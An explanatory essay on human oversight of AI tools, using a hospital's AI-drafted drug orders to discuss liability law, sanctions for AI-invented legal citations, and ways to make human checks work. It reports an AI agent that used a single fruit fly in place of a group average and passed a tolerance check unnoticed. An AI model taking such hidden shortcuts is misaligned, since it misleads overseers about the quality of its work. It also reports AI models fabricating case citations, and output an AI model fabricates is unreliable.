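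Another example, which resembles the hospital's drafting tool, is software that recommends a specific antibiotic for the doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The test sensibly describes what a reviewer needs from a tool, but it assesses what the software is intended to make possible and doesn't limit how many orders a hospital gives each doctor. Qazi's trial also showed that doctors who are able to check an answer may still miss its errors. A tool can therefore avoid FDA review because doctors are able to check it, even if they rarely do.

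### Liability for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make developers pay for some injuries even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If the developer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume a defect. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that what is to be presumed is likely.

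The directive also prevents a developer from using the human check to reduce what it owes the victim. A contract can't limit the developer's liability to an injured person, and the developer still owes the full amount even if somebody else's mistake contributed to the harm. If the drafted antibiotic order resulted from a defect, the woman on warfarin could claim her whole loss from the developer even though a doctor had signed it. The developer could then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law.

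The patient would first have to prove that the tool was defective, which could be difficult for software that only gives advice. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. A developer might therefore argue that its tool merely gave wrong information, while the patient would argue that the software itself was defective. Courts have not yet settled the question.

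The directive mainly covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A person who loses a job or a loan because of a careless recommendation would need to rely on other laws.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that is sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used from defending itself by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had made a similar argument when it suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

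AB 316 leaves other defences intact, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer can't blame the drafting tool for the patient's bleeding, but it can argue that the doctor should have caught the error. The law matters more for agents than for tools, because with a tool there is nearly always a person to blame. Blaming the operator may succeed only in part, however, as in Benavides v. Tesla.

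### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Lawyers' use of AI is a good test of a strict duty on the operator. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires a lawyer who signs a filing to make a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, or produce false content such as citations of cases that don't exist. Invented cases are among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer can usually detect one in a few minutes by looking it up, and opponents and judges have reasons to look too.

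The rule applies whichever tool the lawyer uses. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that even specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent.

The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which a lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation, and a later filing cited another invented case. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered judgment against his client, even though only the lawyer had been in a position to check the citations. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

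Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions. The count rose quickly:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| 18 May 2025 | 87 |
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| April 2026 | 1,352 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |

The first figure comes from The Volokh Conspiracy's *"AI Hallucination Cases," from Courts All Over the World* (2025), and the next two come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The April figure comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. The latest comes from Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Ott's *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work* (2026) also puts the total above 2,000.

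People without a lawyer account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries, according to Vaquill. They have the same duty to check as lawyers but often lack the training. Entries that involve lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be more than double the 2025 total.

Hundreds of lawyers have filed invented material despite a clear rule and well-publicised penalties. The figures don't show what share of lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. If American lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in those nine months of 2026, 361 would be about 0.4 percent of them, or about 0.04 percent if they had filed a million. The share of AI-assisted briefs with invented citations may even be falling, as it would be if lawyers' use of AI had tripled since 2025 while the number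 of cases only doubled.

Better detection may also explain some of the rise. eDiscovery Today doubts this, since better detection would presumably have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a case enters the database only after a court has discussed the AI use, and courts have little reason to recheck old briefs, so the lack of older cases is weak evidence against better detection. The database is also incomplete because, as The Volokh Conspiracy notes, many state trial court decisions never reach a searchable database.

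Invented cases probably make up a larger share of the database than of all AI errors in court filings. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reports that fabricated citations are the most common type of error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Anyone can discover that a case doesn't exist, but somebody has to read a real case to notice that a brief misstates it.

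The counts also can't be used to measure how well the penalties deter, because there is no comparable group of lawyers who face none. Most recorded penalties are modest. Vaquill found a penalty of more than $1 in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median of these was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204.38. Courts also consider what a lawyer does after someone discovers the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

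### Blame without control

The lawyer in the New York case could have looked up every citation. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 paper on the *moral crumple zone* concerns people with much less control. She argues that an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and early accounts put much of the blame on them. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the confused pilots stalled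 the plane. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice for such an emergency, much as Bainbridge had warned.

An operator in a moral crumple zone may still be at fault. The pilots of Flight 447 made serious mistakes, but Elish objects that attention to these mistakes can hide earlier decisions that made them more likely. A doctor who signs a harmful order is in a similar position if the hospital gave her only 29 seconds to read each order.

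In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, by reassuring the public that a person will catch the errors. In his view, they also shift responsibility for the tools' failures from agencies and developers to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to show that a tool is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it.

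The experiments on automation bias support the first part of Green's argument, although people in some of them improved on the machine. His claim that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools is harder to test, because we rarely know whether an agency would have rejected a tool without the promise of human review. But the FDA's test shows how that promise can reduce other scrutiny. Software can avoid device regulation partly because a professional is able to review its advice.

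Spatola reports that Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building similar rules for government AI that include human review. He welcomes this but warns that review could become "procedural theater" if officials have no realistic chance to question the system.

Both criticisms rely on the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. Philosophers have used it to argue that AI can create a *responsibility gap*, and Köhler (2020) sets out the reasoning in *Instrumental Robots*. Current AI systems cannot be morally responsible because they lack the necessary capacities. If a system acts autonomously, its users and developers may be unable to control or foresee what it does, in which case nobody is responsible for any harm it causes.

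Having a person decide on every action doesn't necessarily avoid the gap with a tool AI. The doctor can control the outcome only by declining to sign. If the screen hides the warfarin and she has no time to look for it, she can't foresee the harm, and her power to refuse is of little use. The hospital and the developer had more control over the screen and her time, so holding only the doctor responsible would leave out the people best able to prevent the injury.

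Courts sometimes penalize lawyers differently for errors in the same brief. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports on a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

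### The case for holding the operator responsible

Köhler rejects the responsibility gap. He argues that people can be responsible for using an AI system as they are for using other instruments, including animals that act partly on their own. A farmer who sends a dog to herd sheep is responsible for what it does to them, even though he doesn't control its every step. Köhler writes about moral responsibility and systems that act, but his argument applies at least as well to a tool that leaves the decision to a person.

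Assigning the duty to the user doesn't settle who the user is. A hospital uses a drafting tool to run its wards, and a doctor uses it because the hospital provides it, so either could count as the user. If the hospital knows the tool makes certain errors and doesn't warn the doctor, most people would probably blame the hospital more than the doctor.

A more practical defence is that operators often know the circumstances best. Only someone at the hospital, for example, can ask the woman on warfarin what she takes. This argument is stronger for general-purpose tools. The same language model may help with a wedding speech, a tax return and a drug order, and its developer can't anticipate every use. If the developer had to pay for every harmful use, it might block many useful requests or leave the market.

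Making one person responsible also gives that person a reason to check the tool's output. If several people share the duty and none expects to answer for a mistake, each may leave the checking to the others. The evidence that accountability improves checking is mixed, though, as Mosier's study of pilots illustrates.

Courts can also easily enforce a duty on the operator when nobody can establish what the software did. In 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, the database lists the AI tool as unidentified or implied. A court doesn't need to know which tool invented a case to decide that the lawyer should have looked it up. To sue the developer, the client would have to identify the tool and show what was wrong with it.

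These arguments justify giving the operator a duty, but not relieving everyone else of theirs. A hospital can be liable for overloading its doctors, and a developer for omitting a test for drug interactions, but neither liability excuses a doctor who signs unread orders. Operators who know the circumstances still need time to use that knowledge. Developers can foresee many uses of their tools, though not all, especially when they sell a tool specifically for drafting drug orders.

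## Ways to make the check work, and what they achieve

It is better for a doctor to catch a harmful drug order before the patient gets the drug than for a court to decide afterward who pays for the harm. Researchers have tested several ways to make doctors more likely to catch these orders. Some change what the doctor sees and when, and others change how many orders she has to read.

### Thinking before accepting

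*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people so that they don't just accept the first plausible answer. It aims to reduce automation bias, and hospitals already use forms of it, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

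The study tested three forcing designs. Some participants made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Some waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with forcing |
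|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the success rate on questions the AI got wrong, but people with no AI did much better. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that judging first works best.

Forcing also made no significant difference over all questions combined. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people answered roughly 67 percent of questions correctly with forcing and 72 percent without it. Buçinca and colleagues do not report a test of this gap, and it may be due to chance. If it is real, it matters more with an accurate tool. With a tool that is wrong once in 100 answers, people would lose about 26 right answers for each mistake that forcing prevented, which is worthwhile only if the prevented mistakes are far more harmful than the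 ones forcing causes.

Users did not much like the designs that forced them to think, and rated them as more complex. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People who enjoy demanding thinking showed the clearest dislike and also gained the most. The reviewers who benefit most from forcing may therefore be the first to ask for its removal.

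The evidence for judging first is weaker in trials with doctors. It did not help in the heart-sound trial, and it takes time. In the study by Everett and colleagues, doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they judged first and 631 seconds when the AI did. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds, which was statistically significant, when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. All six were among the 43 who were supposed to judge first, and some had pasted in the case without their own answer. A hospital that wants doctors to judge first would probably need software that enforces it.

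Working out every order before seeing the draft would also use up most of the time a drafting tool saves. A hospital could require it for one order in 20, which would at least give doctors regular practice at prescribing.

### A traffic light for the AI's advice

A *nudge* steers people's choices without restricting them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tests a nudge meant to help doctors look harder at the advice most likely to be wrong. In this randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations.

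Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests and a coloured signal for each case. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the colour depended on the average of three language models' confidence ratings for the recommendation. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100 percent, and orange in between.

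Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This score combines the wrong recommendations with the correct ones, so it doesn't show the nudge's effect on each. If the two groups did equally well on the three correct recommendations, the gain on the wrong ones was about 15 points. If the signals also made doctors doubt some correct recommendations, the gain on the wrong ones must have been larger. The trial also can't separate the effect of the coloured signal from that of the accuracy figure.

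The signal may work less well in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. In ordinary use, the errors would come from ChatGPT, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model that produced the advice. Because language models often make the same mistakes, the signal could be green for an error that all three raters would also make.

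The nudge takes three extra model queries, which cost far less than a few minutes of a doctor's time. But doctors who see orange on most orders will probably stop noticing it.

### Explanations that a reviewer can test

Explanations often just make an AI's answer more convincing, though they are meant to help the reviewer spot bad reasoning. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations increased doctors' agreement with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

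Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign that the system is competent, because evaluating every explanation takes effort.

Explanations help more when they give the reader something to check. Lumbroso describes research by Chen and colleagues in which similar examples improved people's decisions, but showing how much each feature had influenced the AI did not. He also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong answers when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

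The format of a tool's output also affects how well people check it. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each reviewed 20 cases with a language model's help. Step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

Sources can mislead too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors 16 questions each about skin disease. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

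When a doctor was wrong and the AI was right, the doctor switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time if at least one source seemed to support it, and 34 percent if none did. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 35 percent of the time if at least one source seemed to support the AI, and 92 percent if none did. All of these doctors had made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 right answers that the AI contradicted.

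Those 48 decisions are a small sample. Doctors already persuaded by the answer may also have judged its sources more generously, so the study can't establish that the sources caused the change. But the AI was right on 93 percent of the questions where most doctors saw support for its answer, and on 66 percent of the others. This gave doctors good reason to trust an answer that seemed supported, so a misleading source could do a lot of harm.

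In the warfarin case, a genuine guideline could support the antibiotic without mentioning the interaction. Lumbroso's proposal would help more. He wants every consequential choice to come with the condition that would have changed it. The draft might state, "This antibiotic assumes that the patient takes no blood thinner." The doctor could check that by asking the patient one question. Lumbroso supports the idea with examples from his own projects, which he presents as illustrations, not controlled evidence. The proposal works only if the tool picks the condition that matters, since doctors would soon stop reading drafts that listed 30 conditions.

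### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

Most hospitals can't tell whether any of these changes work, because they don't know how many harmful orders their doctors miss. Airports measure this kind of error by testing their X-ray screeners with a technique called *threat image projection*. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A message then tells the screener that they caught a test image or missed one, and the airport records how many of these planted threats its screeners detect.

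It also counters the prevalence effect, because screeners see weapons more often and get feedback. In laboratory work published in 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep detecting targets when they became rare again.

A hospital could copy the method. Suppose its software adds 200 altered orders over 20 days, each with an error that would harm a patient, and cancels any that a doctor signs. Doctors miss 40 of them, so the estimated miss rate m is 40/200, or 20 percent. Chance affects this figure, and a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives a range for the true rate:

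[m + z²/2n ± z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 200 and z = 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, the result is about 15 to 26 percent. If the group's tool drafts 100 harmful orders a day, about 15 to 26 of them probably reach patients. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many planted orders.

The method can't estimate one doctor's miss rate precisely. If she sees five planted orders and misses one, the estimate is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 62 percent.

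The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. If they are all doses ten times too high, doctors may catch nearly every one and still miss most drug interactions. The hospital could base the errors on past accidents, including some where the crucial fact is in another clinic's letter. It should also count how many good orders the doctors reject, since they could catch more planted errors just by rejecting more orders.

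Planting harmful orders can also change the miss rate it is meant to measure. Ten planted orders a day make little difference if the tool already drafts 100 harmful ones. If the tool drafts only 10, the planted orders double the number of errors doctors see, so doctors may be more alert than they would be without the test. This is good for patients, but the hospital can't assume that the miss rate would stay the same once it stopped planting.

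At three minutes each, 200 planted orders take only ten hours of doctors' time. The bigger concerns are that the software might fail to cancel a planted order and that doctors might feel their employer is trying to trick them. Telling them about the programme in advance, without revealing which orders are planted, would make it fairer. A planted error tests whether a person detects a problem, which a camera that tracks a driver's eyes cannot do.

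### Reviewing fewer cases

*Selective review* sends people only the cases that are risky or hard to reverse. For example, a coding agent could edit files freely when the programmer can restore an earlier version, but ask before deleting a database. Selective review addresses lack of time and alert fatigue. It also weakens the prevalence effect, because errors are more common among the cases people see.

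In the earlier example, ten doctors had 29 seconds for each of 10,000 orders and let 60 of the 100 harmful ones through. Suppose software picks out the 1,000 riskiest orders, including 80 of the harmful ones, and the doctors review only those. They now have almost five minutes for each. If they miss 20 percent of the 80, 16 harmful orders get past them and another 20 go out without review. The number of harmful orders that get through falls from 60 to 36 with no extra staff.

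The result depends heavily on the software that chooses which orders doctors review. If the 1,000 orders it chose included only 50 of the harmful ones, doctors would miss 10 of those and another 50 would go out without review, for a total of 60 again. The hospital would need to keep checking a random sample of the orders the software doesn't choose. If doctors checked 100 of these a day and missed 20 percent of the harmful ones, they would find a harmful order about every six days, which is slow but might be enough to reveal a serious decline over several months.

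### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for a redesigned check comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers with less work. In the standard arrangement, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the new one, an AI system scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

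The workload fell because most mammograms needed only one reading. If a tenth need two readings and the rest need one, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200. That is a 45 percent reduction, almost exactly what the trial found. The trial also detected the extra cancers without a significant rise in false alarms.

*Interval cancers*, which appear between one screening and the next, roughly indicate what the radiologists missed. If all of them count as misses, radiologists missed about 20 percent of cancers with AI support and 26 percent without it, though the difference in interval cancers was small enough to be chance. But some interval cancers grow too quickly to be visible at the earlier screening, and some of the extra cancers that radiologists found might never have harmed the patient.

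Several features probably helped. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, so a low score could not clear a woman by itself. The radiologists judged the image directly instead of relying on the AI's description of it. The second reader's time went to the women most likely to have cancer. The readers were specialists. Screening programmes also eventually learn about many of their mistakes, because the cancers they miss show up later.

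MASAI tested all these features together, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. The AI's marks may have mattered more than the change in who read what. A hospital that copied only the reduction in reading, by letting orders with low risk scores through unread, would leave out a part of the design that may well have protected patients.

### AI critics and their false alarms

An AI critic that points out possible errors can help a reviewer who is short of time or knowledge, since it can cover more drug interactions than any doctor knows. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also flagged problems that did not exist. People working with the critic flagged fewer nonexistent problems than the critic did alone.

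False alarms become a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose a critic flags 90 percent of harmful orders and 5 percent of good ones. If 100 of a day's 10,000 orders are harmful, it flags 90 harmful orders and 495 good ones, so about 85 percent of its warnings are false. If the developer improves the drafting tool until only 10 orders a day are harmful, the critic raises about 500 false alarms and 9 true ones. Doctors would then have good reason to ignore it, as they ignore many of the drug warnings they get now.

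At a minute each, 500 false alarms take more than eight hours of doctors' time a day. The hospital could tell the critic to flag only the clearest errors, but the critic would then miss more of the others. It may be better to give the critic information that the drafting tool lacked. With access to the clinic's letter, the critic could catch the warfarin interaction, which can't be detected from the draft and the hospital's notes alone.

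### What developers and deployers have to provide

All of these remedies depend on people other than the reviewer. Passi and Singh (2026) describe what those people should provide to the reviewer in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. They conclude that oversight requires knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, real control over it, and the ability to intervene in time.

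In their view, developers concentrate on intervention because it is easier to add an approval button than to give a usable account of an agent's work. Users need that account to tell when to pause the agent.

An acceptable result can hide a bad method. In one case, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the permitted margin, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. The same method would have given a wrong answer with an unusual fly.

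Examining every step is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling over 7,000 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. They recommend that developers let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and that they show users the few signs that matter for the task. A researcher in the laboratory used a simple graph of a walking fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate, so he could quickly see whether the agent had analysed the wrong data. But an error that shifted every label by one video frame could leave such graphs looking normal.

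They argue that deployers should give reviewers time, training and the authority to stop the system. Deployers should also secure the right to inspect the developer's records after a failure, and decide in advance what counts as an incident. The hospital, for example, would negotiate access to the drafting tool's logs before buying it, because the developer has less reason to agree after a patient has bled.

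Passi and Singh based these recommendations on fieldwork in one laboratory and on other research, and did not test whether following them lowers the miss rate. The recommendations are also about agents, which take more steps than drafting tools. Their obvious drawback is that they deliberately restore some of the delays that companies buy AI to remove. Passi and Singh accept this and argue that the task is to decide where a delay is worth having.

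### Estimating harm before anyone sees the output

A developer can also have the system do some of the checking by adding a separate model that estimates the chance that an output will cause harm. If the estimate is too high, the software withholds the output or sends it to a specialist. The guardrail in Scientist AI works this way. This addresses the reviewer's limits, because the doctor doesn't have to catch an order that the software has already stopped.

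Somebody has to set the threshold. Let q be the estimated chance that an order is harmful, H the damage a harmful order does, and D the damage from needlessly delaying a good one. Holding the order is better when qH is greater than (1 − q)D, which means when

q > D / (D + H)

If a harmful order does 99 times as much damage as a needless delay, the software should hold any order with an estimated risk above 1 percent. For a patient with a severe infection, a delay is more dangerous, so the threshold should be higher.

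A hospital that adds such a model gives up a premise of the argument for tool AI, that the product needs no built-in assessment of outcomes because the operator will make one. The developer now has to decide which harms count, how likely each one is and how much delay to accept. The part that drafts the orders can still ignore outcomes, but the system as a whole now includes some assessment of them.

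The doctors' check still matters, since the model will miss some harmful orders, especially if it lacks the same records as the drafting tool. But doctors may become less careful once they know that software has screened the orders. Suppose the model stops 70 of the 100 harmful orders each day. If doctors miss 20 percent of the remaining 30, only 6 reach patients, compared with 20 before. If they relax and miss 60 percent, 18 reach patients, and almost all of the benefit is lost. The hospital could measure how many errors doctors miss by continuing to plant some among the orders that the model lets through.
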